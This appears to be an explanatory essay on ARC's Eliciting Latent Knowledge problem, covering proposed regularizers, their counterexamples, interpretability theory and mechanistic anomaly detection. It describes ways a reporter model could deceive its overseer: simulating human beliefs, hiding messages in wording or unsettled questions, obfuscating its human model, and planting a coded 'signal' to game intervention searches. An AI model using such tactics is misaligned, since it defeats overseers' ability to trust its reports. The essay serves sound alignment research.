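A reporter "works well" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to someone who has seen the predicted videos. Nobody can count all such predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate the number by searching for the simplest one. Let |M| be the length of the real predictor M, |R| the length of the reporter, and |M′| the length of the simplest predictor that still gets plausible answers from R. Slightly simplified, their penalty is

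|M| − |M′| + |R|

A short M′ means that the reporter would suit many predictors. The formula also rewards a reporter whose definitions can be reused to describe the predictor. A good translation contains a lot of information about how the predictor is built, so describing the predictor and the translator together may take little more space than describing the predictor alone. A simulator's model of people does not shorten the joint description in this way.

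With invented numbers, let the predictor be 1,000 million bits long, the translator 200 million and the simulator 100 million. Suppose that the simplest predictor that fits the translator has 850 million bits, and the simplest that fits the simulator has 10 million. In millions of bits, the penalties are

translator: 1,000 − 850 + 200 = 350

simulator: 1,000 − 10 + 100 = 1,090

The translator wins easily, even though it is twice as long as the simulator.

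The breaker responds with a simulator that checks which predictor it is attached to. It stores a description of the predictor it expects and, before each answer, compares one randomly chosen detail with the attached predictor. If the detail doesn't match, it outputs nonsense. Otherwise it simulates a person. This reporter works only with the real predictor, so M′ is M itself and the first two terms cancel. The checks take hardly any time, and a few of them can make the reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator.

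The stored description still counts towards the reporter's length. In the example, it brings the penalty to 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 million bits, so the trick doesn't help. But if the predictor's description is only 50 million bits long, the checking simulator's penalty is 150 million. The simulator is then chosen over the translator, whose penalty is at least its own length, 200 million, because M′ is never longer than M. A huge predictor can have a short description if a few rules govern a great many variables, as in the Game of Life.

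A realistic predictor could hardly be that short, because it also has to model what rooms usually contain, including people and their psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the method work. The simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well as the translator does, so the rest of the predictor would have to make up the difference. They did not consider the question settled, and they saw real promise in specificity when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case.

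The plausibility test also has to be demanding. If people only check whether answers fit the predicted videos, the simplest predictor that passes predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, and it passes with almost any reporter. To exclude it, people would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be gone if a thief gets in.

The same idea can shorten the translator. If the predictor describes the world in quarks, the reporter doesn't have to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. It could state that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, then search for the arrangement that fits. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds could then be used to check the result. It is hard, however, to define the range of definitions to search so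 that it excludes the simulator. Otherwise the search may return "whatever would make a person believe there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues hoped that machine learning could find a suitable range, but did not know whether one exists.

### Answers that do not fit together

The simulator works out the most convincing answer to each question separately. Its answers may look perfect for a single scene but form a pattern that makes no sense across thousands of scenes. The overseer can look for such patterns by running the predictor on as many scenes as the budget allows.

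In the 2021 report's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over a certain range of plans, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, that helps corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. People can notice X but see no significance in it, so they still put the probability of tampering at 1%. The predictor and people both give a 1% chance of stopping the robber, and we can treat stopping him and tampering as independent.

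The diamond looks safe on camera if either event happens. When X is present, the probability of this is

predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50

human: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

The simulator takes the video from the predictor, so in about half of these scenes it has to explain a diamond that looks safe. It does so as a person would. Tampering and a successful defence seem equally unlikely beforehand, so each gets a probability of about 0.5 afterwards. There is little reason to suppose that both happened, since either is enough to explain the video:

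P(tampering | X, looks safe) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50

P(both | X, looks safe) = 0.0001 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.005

Multiplying by the predictor's 0.50 gives the frequencies that the simulator reports over all scenes with X.

| What happened, given X | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Robber stopped only | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |

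(The 2021 report gives 0.5% for the simulator's "both", but its own method leads to about 0.25%.)

According to the simulator, each event happens in about a quarter of the scenes. If the events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of scenes, but the simulator reports both in only 0.25%. The correlation between them is about −0.32, whereas the translator's is zero. The negative correlation arises because a person who has found one explanation for the video no longer needs the other, not because anything in the vault makes one event less likely when the other happens.

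A short calculation shows when this happens. Let a and b be the probabilities that people give to the two events, p = a + b − ab the probability they give to a diamond that looks safe, and q the predictor's probability for the same picture. The covariance in the simulator's reports is

(q · ab / p) × (1 − q / p)

The correlation the simulator reports is negative if people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, positive if they overestimate it, and zero if they agree with the predictor. The overseer can therefore predict which sign to penalise. The overseer asks the reporter about four statements together (X is present, there was tampering, the diamond is safe, the diamond looks safe) and counts how often each of the 16 combinations occurs. In a real vault the events might not be independent, perhaps because the system has the resources for only one of them. The simulator would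 still report a more negative correlation than the translator whenever q is greater than p.

Christiano and colleagues had another reason to hope such checks would be hard to cheat. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Each witness's answers must fit the other's, but neither knows what the other was asked. Similarly, a reporter answering about one scene has no information about which other scenes the overseer will compare it with, so honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

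However, a reporter can start from the simulator's answers and correct them. It looks for a property of the current scene and two events whose correlation the simulator would distort, then shifts its answers to reduce the distortion while keeping them compatible with the video. It repeats this for as many combinations as it needs to lower its loss. It may even overcorrect and appear more consistent than the translator, whose honest answers won't perfectly match the human's model because that model contains errors.

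To correct in the right direction, the reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe when X is present. The straightforward way is to run the huge predictor on several scenes with X, but that could take more computation than translating. An intermediate-sized model, slightly better than the human's, may reveal most of the same mistakes. In ARC's illustration, the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths of the computation of one run of the predictor.

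Christiano and colleagues suspected that there is always some way to cheat consistency checks. They reasoned that otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually have several consistent stories and prefer the simplest. They called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

### Answers that another system can use

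The translator's answers depend on what happened in the room, while the simulator's depend only on how the room looks on video. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more strongly to changes in the predictor's latent state.

Many different events could have produced any given video, so a bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a random seed to pick an explanation that a person would accept. Its answers then vary with the latent state but reveal nothing about it. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

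The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that are useful as well as varied. In the usual version, a second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when the guesses are accurate. If the second AI has limited computing power, random answers should help it very little, while honest answers describe the scene in an easily usable form.

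The reporter can defeat this by hiding messages in its answers. The simplest way is to vary the wording, so that "the diamond is there" means one thing and "there is the diamond" means another. It can also use the questions that people can't settle. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" one time in a hundred. Honest answers are nearly always "no", so together they carry only about 1.6 bits, while a reporter that answers arbitrarily can send 20 bits about the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center considered such channels practically always available, so it gave honourable mentions to entries that these channels defeated.

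The winning entries closed these channels by stripping out the wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to agree with one another. The reporter then has to hide its message in the choice of one complete and believable story, which ARC admitted might take too much computation. ARC's counterexample assumes that some details of the world, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, affect nothing else the overseer asks about. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about how unfavourable the world is, and paid prizes for the proposals that forced ARC to make it. An overseer can avoid irrelevant questions like the one about the moon, but any scene where tampering is possible contains many details that the video leaves open, including whether tampering took place.

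Rewarding answers that help a person predict the video would be worse. The simulator has access to the whole video before it answers, and it describes a world that works as people expect. Someone who reasons from that description will predict the video well, even when the description is false.

A related plan makes the predictor rely on honest communication to produce its forecasts. Partway through a forecast, the predictor translates its state into human terms and passes it to a model that reasons as people do. That model reasons for a while, and the predictor uses the result to continue. A simulator would gain nothing from this, because it would have to do all the human reasoning itself before it could describe the scene. *ELK Proposal*, from February 2022, adds that the handover should come at random times, so that the translating component cannot detect whether its output will be used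 in the forecast or as a final answer.

But giving the human model honest information may not be the best way to get useful work out of it. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that needs the result of a calculation. It gives the human model a description of an imaginary room where everything depends on the output of a computer in the corner. The human model then does the calculation, and its beliefs have almost nothing to do with the vault. In *ELK Proposal*, the counterexample is a component that shows the human model pictures from extra cameras that don't exist. The pictures are accurate and helpful in training. When a later plan would have fooled those cameras too, the human model concludes that the diamond is safe. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% probability that every simple design has a counterexample.

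### Small changes and sudden answers

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, for an approach that the Alignment Research Center describes as requiring the reporter to be continuous. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Putting up the screen takes one second the first time, and each later attempt takes half as long as the last. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice it.

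The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the translator answers "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" both times. The simulator answers "no" for the first nine thefts and "yes" for the tenth, because it infers what is in the room from the picture, and that inference can change abruptly even when the picture changes smoothly. The overseer could look for pairs of scenes in which the predictor's activations are very close and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart.

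Choosing the smoother reporter works only if nearby activations describe similar scenes. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, where adding the equivalent of "not" to one sentence would barely change the activations but would describe a very different scene. An honest translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and the simulator might be the smoother of the two.

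The overseer could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, such as one in which the scene develops continuously over time. But events in the world can also be discontinuous. When a ball rolls towards a ridge, a slight difference in momentum can determine whether it crosses or rolls back, and so where it is a few seconds later. It isn't clear that a suitable representation always exists. ARC neither received nor found a definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably smoother than the simulator.

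### Reading less of the predictor

Other contestants proposed limiting how much of the predictor's state a reporter can use. Versions that let the reporter choose what to read fail for the same reason as the penalty on late reading. Two other versions don't let the reporter choose.

In the first, the translator must answer each question from a small, fixed set of activations. This suits a predictor that simulates the room point by point, where a question about the pedestal concerns only the points near it. It fails on a predictor that keeps a running list of facts. Where that predictor records the theft might depend on which facts it recorded earlier, or on unimportant details, so a translator that can look only in fixed places cannot find the answer.

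In the second variant, the overseer trains many reporters and gives each a random selection of activations, hoping that some selections will be enough for translating but not for simulating. This fails if a translator needs any 300 of the predictor's 1,000 activations and a simulator needs any 30, because every selection large enough for the translator is also large enough for the simulator. Choosing the activations more cleverly might help somewhat, but ARC thought the same counterexample would apply.

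Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an anonymous contestant called "P" proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A separate model, the compressor, reduces the state to a short summary Z, which must be good enough to answer a large set of questions without allowing anyone to reconstruct the video. Without the video, it should be hard for the reporter to infer what a person would believe.

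But the compressor can simulate a person itself. It can work out how likely a person would think each possible set of answers is and give the most likely sets the shortest codes. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p. If a person who has seen a flawless video is 99% sure that all is well, "all is well" takes about 0.01 bits. A theft hidden behind a photo, which the person considers a one-in-a-thousand possibility, takes about 10 bits. A summary built this way is shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the latent state that means nothing to people. It also contains their mistakes, so a reporter that reads it faithfully will repeat them.

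This was the other counterexample that ARC said needed an additional pessimistic assumption. The simplest form of the code requires the compressor to go through every possible world, which no real system could do. In some settings this can be approximated with little compute, and ARC had to assume such a setting. ARC agreed that compression makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

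### Changing the predictor and asking again

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that does more than read the latent state. It changes the state and observes what follows:

1. The reporter answers questions about a scene.
2. Someone poses a hypothetical, such as "What if the diamond were not in the room?"
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
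4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on what has changed.
5. The reporter, with no memory of the earlier steps, answers further questions about the new state, and a person judges whether its answers are plausible.

To make a translator say the diamond is missing, the smallest change is to the variables that track the diamond. Recomputing the rest gives a coherent scene without the diamond. A simulator says the diamond is missing only if the video suggests it, so the search has to change the video or whatever produces it. The scene may then contain an empty pedestal with no sign of how it became empty, and the simulator's answers to other questions will look odd.

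A second advantage of the proposal is that the person who posed the hypothetical knows the right answer, however complicated the scene is. If they ask for a scene in which the diamond is gone but the video stays the same, a reporter that only predicts what a viewer would believe will report that the diamond is there, and the person will know that this is wrong. People who stage thefts also know the right answer, but their labels cover only thefts that people can carry out.

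ARC first objected that the change may be hard to make. If the reporter's answer depends on activations spread throughout the predictor, no small change produces a scene in which only the diamond is different. In the second counterexample, the reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If the signal is altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and simulates a person who has been told about it.

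With this reporter, the smallest change that produces the answer "the diamond is gone" is to write "suppose the diamond is gone" into the signal. The search selects this change because it is much smaller than a real intervention. The reporter then answers every further question as if the diamond were gone and passes the plausibility test, although the predictor's representation of the room hasn't changed.

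A later attempt to repair the proposal adds random noise to the altered state before the reporter sees it, to erase any message. The overseer repeats this many times and penalises reporters whose answers change more under noise in the hypothetical scene than in the real one. Noise alone isn't enough, because the message can be stored in many copies. Noise could even hurt the translator more, since it may alter the scene the translator reads, while the message can include a record of the original scene.

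The repair therefore combines noise with a penalty on the number of activations changed. Noise easily erases a message stored in one place, and storing copies in many places raises the penalty. Whether this works depends on how many activations an honest change would alter. Suppose the message is 40 bits long and each bit is stored eleven times, using 440 activations. If noise flips one activation in ten, taking the majority of each group of eleven still recovers the entire message about 99% of the time. An honest change to 100 activations would incur a smaller penalty than this message, but one that had to alter 10,000 would incur a larger penalty. The repair therefore fails on the kind of predictor that ARC raised in its first objection, where knowledge about the diamond is spread out.

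In another version, one reporter makes the change and a different one answers the questions. This helps unless both have learned the same code. Compressing the altered state might also remove a message, though the message could survive if it is hidden in something that affects the forecast.

### A simulator that hides its model of people

The most direct approach is to search the reporter for a model of human reasoning. Contestants suggested having a second AI read the reporter's activations and try to predict human behaviour from them. They also suggested that the overseer measure how much the reporter's weights would have to change for it to predict people well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a network known to model people.

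The simulator and the translator both answer the training questions well, so the test has to measure something else. It could check how much a reporter helps predict people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which the training set leaves out, or their estimates of how sure they are. Unlike a translator, a simulator should contain most of what is needed to make these predictions.

ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose workings have been scrambled. It gives the same answers as an ordinary simulator, but its human model is hard to find in the weights or adapt to another task. Cryptographers study an extreme form of this scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program into a scrambled one that does the same thing. If two programs of equal length give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled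 version came from.

The Alignment Research Center noted that such obfuscation was widely considered plausible. If it exists, the overseer could read all of the reporter's weights and still learn nothing useful beyond what its answers show. Undoing the scrambling could take more work than building a model of people from scratch, so the reporter's weights would give the second AI no advantage. Each of the concrete proposals would also fail against much simpler scrambling.

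Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but ARC's worst case allows for that. In the earlier table of invented lengths, the translator for a trillion-bit predictor is ten times as long as the simulator, so a scrambled simulator could be five times its original length and still be half as long as the translator. Proposals in this family received honourable mentions because this follows from assumptions that ARC had already published.

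The same trick defeats an attempt to strengthen specificity. Two contestants wanted to penalise any reporter that could easily be modified to work with many predictors. This penalty seems to apply to the simulator that checks which predictor it is paired with, because removing the check leaves an ordinary simulator. But if the check and the simulator are scrambled together, nobody can easily remove the check.

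A separate question is whether gradient descent would ever find a scrambled simulator. Under ARC's contest rules, entrants should expect counterexamples in which the model does whatever gives the lowest loss. A builder can answer by showing that training would not realistically find such a model, or that the method works even if it does. Here the penalty favors scrambling, because a simulator has a higher loss when its model of people is visible than when it is hidden.

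## What makes one reading of a network correct

An overseer who distrusts every trained reporter might try to read the predictor directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that works out how networks compute their outputs, do this with existing models. They study units, connections and patterns of activation until they can explain what each part does.

In a short appendix, Christiano and colleagues argue that interpreting a network is very close to training a reporter. Both are fairly easy if one unit holds the answer, and hardest in ARC's worst cases, where the rule for a human concept is more complex than the predictor. A flexible reporter can then "make up" the structure that people are looking for, and so can a researcher who searches through enough candidate explanations. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how complex an interpretation has to be and how anyone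 decides that it is correct.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A reading of a network is a rule that turns its activations into answers. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 scenes but can't label ten others, each of which may contain a hidden theft. If any rule is allowed, the labels are compatible with all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers to those ten scenes. Only one combination is right about all ten, and people can't tell which from the labels.

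The overseer therefore needs some further rule, J, that scores the readings themselves:

chosen reading = the reading with the lowest J, among those that match the labels

J might measure the reading's length or count the activations it uses, or it might be a researcher's sense that an explanation looks contrived. Christiano and colleagues expect researchers to check whether their interpretations of different parts of the network agree and to judge which interpretation is less likely to have created the concept from scratch. They point out that such judgments amount to regularizers, like the penalties in the two previous sections.

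If someone could write these judgments down completely, they would have a plausible solution to ELK, because they could use the description to train a reporter or automate interpretability. Without a complete description, nobody can be sure that a collection of ad hoc methods will work on more powerful models. Christiano and colleagues think the more important difference between ELK and interpretability is that interpretability researchers don't usually aim for a method that works in the worst case.

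### Putnam's rock

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter everything in a brain. Many have argued that even this would leave us far from understanding thought. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers often have this kind of access to neural networks, limited only by computing power.

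One reason for pessimism is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). If Putnam was right, a rock implements every finite automaton, meaning every machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so its conditions in each minute differ from those in every other minute. We can therefore use "A" for any condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" for any condition it is in during the other three. With these labels, the rock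 goes through ABABABA, as the machine would. Different labels would match a different program.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only a single run, while a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The rock might have behaved differently if a breeze had cooled it at 12:03. But Chalmers finds that fairly simple additions meet the objection. A system implements every automaton that has no inputs if it contains a clock that steps through its states whatever happens and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it.

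To implement automata with inputs, a system also needs a memory that records every input so far. A system with a dial and such a memory implements every automaton that produces the same outputs as it does from the same inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With a dial and an input memory added, the device also implements a program that does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The record of inputs lets an interpreter match each state of the device to the right stage of the calculation, although the device never calculates anything.

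Chalmers responds by requiring more structure. The program's state must have separate components, each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. This rules out far more systems, but it relies on knowing which physical parts to treat as components.

### Solving for Karl

The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), which Chalmers (2025) discusses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We start with every useful physical fact about a man called Karl, but we know nothing about his mind. The task is to "solve for the rest", which includes what he believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs expressed in our language as well as in Karl's own, so his problem includes the translation that ARC wants from a reporter. Donald Davidson,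 whom Lewis was answering, had allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour.

In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment, and tries to work out its beliefs and goals, or whatever states play those roles in a machine. An ideal system would keep a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. The log has to record the program's attitude to each statement as well as the statement itself, because in the vault, activations that stand for a theft might mean that the predictor expects one, or only that it is considering the possibility.

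A complete theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another would solve the problem in principle. Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to such a theory, and that it isn't obvious whether one is possible. Most existing theories use one or both of two principles:

- **Information.** A state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned.
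- **Use.** A state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about.

The information principle is hard to apply to the vault because the overseer has few correctly labelled scenes in which the picture of the diamond doesn't match what is really there. Chalmers notes that researchers can know the truth in artificial settings such as board games, but that this is much harder in realistic ones. To apply the use principle, the overseer could change the activations and observe the effects. This requires no labels, but the overseer must decide what to change.

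Some philosophers also hold that meaning depends partly on what is outside the system. In Putnam's example, a person on a distant planet is just like you, but the clear liquid there isn't H₂O, so their word "water" refers to something else. If this is right, even a complete record of a network's internals would not determine what its states refer to. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is probably enough for the vault, because the owner only needs to know whether the stone that was on the pedestal is still there.

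### One circuit, two sets of variables

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make the question of what to change more precise. In this theory, a simple algorithm describes a complicated system if a mapping connects their states and the two still match when someone intervenes on them. The test therefore covers what would happen as well as what does happen, as Chalmers demanded in 1996.

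One of their examples is a small circuit that receives two pairs of symbols. It answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

| Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

On the "compare" reading, the circuit stores whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. On the "copy" reading, it stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, then copies the answer to the output. Any two columns of the table determine the third, so either set of stored facts can be calculated from the other.

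Changing only the stored result for the left pair means a different physical change to the circuit under each reading. Under the "compare" reading, it means keeping the right pair's result fixed, and the answer flips. Under the "copy" reading, it means keeping the answer fixed, and the answer stays the same. Each change has the effect that its own reading predicts, so the readings only seem to disagree about the experiment.

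If the circuit had a separate wire for each pair, most people would prefer the "compare" reading, for the reason behind Chalmers's remedy. Neural networks often spread a variable over many units and use the same units for several variables, so the wiring may not make either reading the obvious choice. Geiger and colleagues warn that researchers may attribute too many representations to a system if their rules about which mappings to allow are too loose.

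### Untrained networks that pass the test

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens when the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Its test swaps a variable between two runs of a network. Suppose both pairs match in the first run, but the left pair doesn't match in the second. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly store the left pair's result from the second run into the first. If the "compare" reading is right, the network should now output "no". The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

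Because a variable may be spread over a whole layer, the researcher first uses a one-to-one function φ to convert the layer's activations into a new list of numbers, and assigns some of these numbers to the variable. After the swap, the inverse of φ converts the numbers back. If h₁ and h₂ are the layer's activations in the two runs, the network continues from

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h₁), with the variable's numbers taken from φ(h₂) )

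Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
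- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If activations are different for every input, φ can use them to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would store at that point, and write it into the list. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can turn the new combination into any activations that lead to the right output, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The mapping then carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the interpreter of Chalmers's zero-printing device relies on its record of inputs.

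The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second condition almost certainly holds for a newly initialised transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also give reasons to expect the third to hold in practice, though it can fail in theory.

They then trained mappings on real networks, including a small one that had learned the task with two pairs. With a linear φ, which rotates or reflects the space of activations, the score for the "compare" reading fell sharply in the third layer, as if the separate results were no longer easy to reach there. With a flexible non-linear φ, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

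The other networks were language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, a model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm stores only whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. A non-linear mapping scored 100% on this task for untrained models of every size, and an eight-layer mapping scored almost 100% on the largest model throughout its training. That model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

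An untrained model has not learned who gives what to whom, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping. Christiano and colleagues had this failure in mind when they wrote that a reporter could make up the structure. The failure also occurred in a test that intervenes on the network, a method many researchers had hoped would be more reliable than looking for correlations.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set. It scored low, so it had learned something specific to the names it was trained on.

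### Counting the rivals

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for an almost complete search for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

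They first listed every part of the network that could do the task alone and looked for ways to read each part's units as logical operations. They found 85 such parts, or circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543. They then searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

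| Change to the experiment | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Widening the hidden layers from two units to five | The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms |
| Training one network on several logical tasks at once | The number fell as they added tasks, up to four, with no clear change after that |

Méloux and colleagues found no network with exactly one reading when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% with exactly one mapping when they started from algorithms. Their circuit counts for the widened networks are underestimates, because they left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

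These numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty for ELK. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but the vault's owner doesn't care which units represent the diamond. Many readings would be harmless if they all gave the same answer about a hidden theft. The experiment can't show how often readings that agree on familiar cases disagree on unfamiliar ones, because XOR has only four possible inputs, all with known outputs. The number of explanations fell with more tasks, which is mildly encouraging because a predictor has to do many things at once.

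Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. The reply works for many purposes, but the vault's owner needs to know which of two readings that fit equally well is right about the diamond.

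### What limits on the mapping achieve

Most interpretability researchers reject arbitrary mappings and prefer readings that are linear and simple and that pass causal tests. These limits exclude many invented readings.

Simplicity helps because there are fewer short readings that could pass a set of checks by luck. Fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ readings take at most K bits to write down. As a rough calculation, suppose a wrong reading has a one-half chance of passing each yes-or-no check. The expected number of wrong readings that pass n independent checks is then less than 2ᴷ⁺¹⁻ⁿ. For readings of up to 1,000 bits and 1,100 checks, that number is below 2⁻⁹⁹, so a short reading that passes is very unlikely to have done so by luck. For readings of a million bits, 1,100 checks give almost no protection against lucky passes.

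The human simulator passes every check that relies on a person's judgment of the video, because it predicts what that person would say. A limit on a reading's length can exclude arbitrary readings and still allow the human simulator, which may be shorter than the translator. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubted that one extra unit was a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

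Linearity has better experimental support. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to 100% only after full training. This suggests that the mapping mostly reflected what the model had learned. However, it sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear readings on this evidence, but found no formal argument for them.

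A linear reading can also find structure that isn't there if there are too few labels. A weighted sum of 10,000 activations can match any labels on 10,000 scenes if the activation patterns are linearly independent. Restricting readings to linear ones is useful only when there are many more scenes than activations, or when the reading succeeds on scenes it was not fitted to. Even then, it helps only if the network stores the concept linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

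Causal tests can distinguish some readings that correlations can't. Suppose switching off certain activations makes the forecast show an empty pedestal. Those activations might represent the diamond or only the picture of it. In a scene where a photo covers the lens for ten seconds and then falls off, changing the predictor's variable for the diamond should affect the forecast only after the photo falls, while changing its variable for the picture should also affect the earlier frames. If the photo never falls, changing the diamond variable may have no effect for the test to measure.

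Testing a mapping on new cases, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names, reveals whether it has memorised its examples, but only where somebody knows the right answers.

Together, the limits give researchers good reason to trust a reading when the concept has a short description in terms of the network's internal representations and people can check the reading on many varied scenes. The first condition may well hold for many everyday concepts, particularly if they are natural latents. It fails in ARC's worst case, where the translation can be longer than the predictor, so a limit strict enough to exclude invented readings would also exclude the correct one.

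Christiano and colleagues suggest another way to judge a reading that fits well. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reading matches up the right parts of their models. Then

odds of H after seeing the fit = odds of H before × P(fit | H) / P(fit | not H)

Suppose the odds that a reading is correct start at one to a million, and a correct reading would certainly fit. If a wrong reading would fit this well only once in a billion times, a good fit raises the odds to a thousand to one in favour of the reading. But a human simulator searches for a consistent story about each video, and the flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues were trained to pass the swap test. Both would fit whether or not they were right, so their fit hardly changes the odds. To use this method, the overseer has to know why a reading fits, and can't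 learn that from how well it fits.

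## Explaining a prediction instead of translating it

In 2022, ARC stopped looking for a rule that translates the predictor's variables into human concepts and began asking why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. If the forecast comes about in the usual way, the diamond is probably in the vault. Otherwise, the overseer can reject the plan without knowing how the forecast came about.

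The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this approach. In 2021 ARC had already called examining the "reasons" for consistency its top candidate for a solution, and over the following year it shifted almost all of its work to this approach.

### The usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection has three steps:

1. Collect trusted scenes, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there.
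2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond in these scenes.
3. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, test whether π accounts for that forecast too.

People have to keep tampering out of the trusted scenes, but they never have to label a theft that would fool them.

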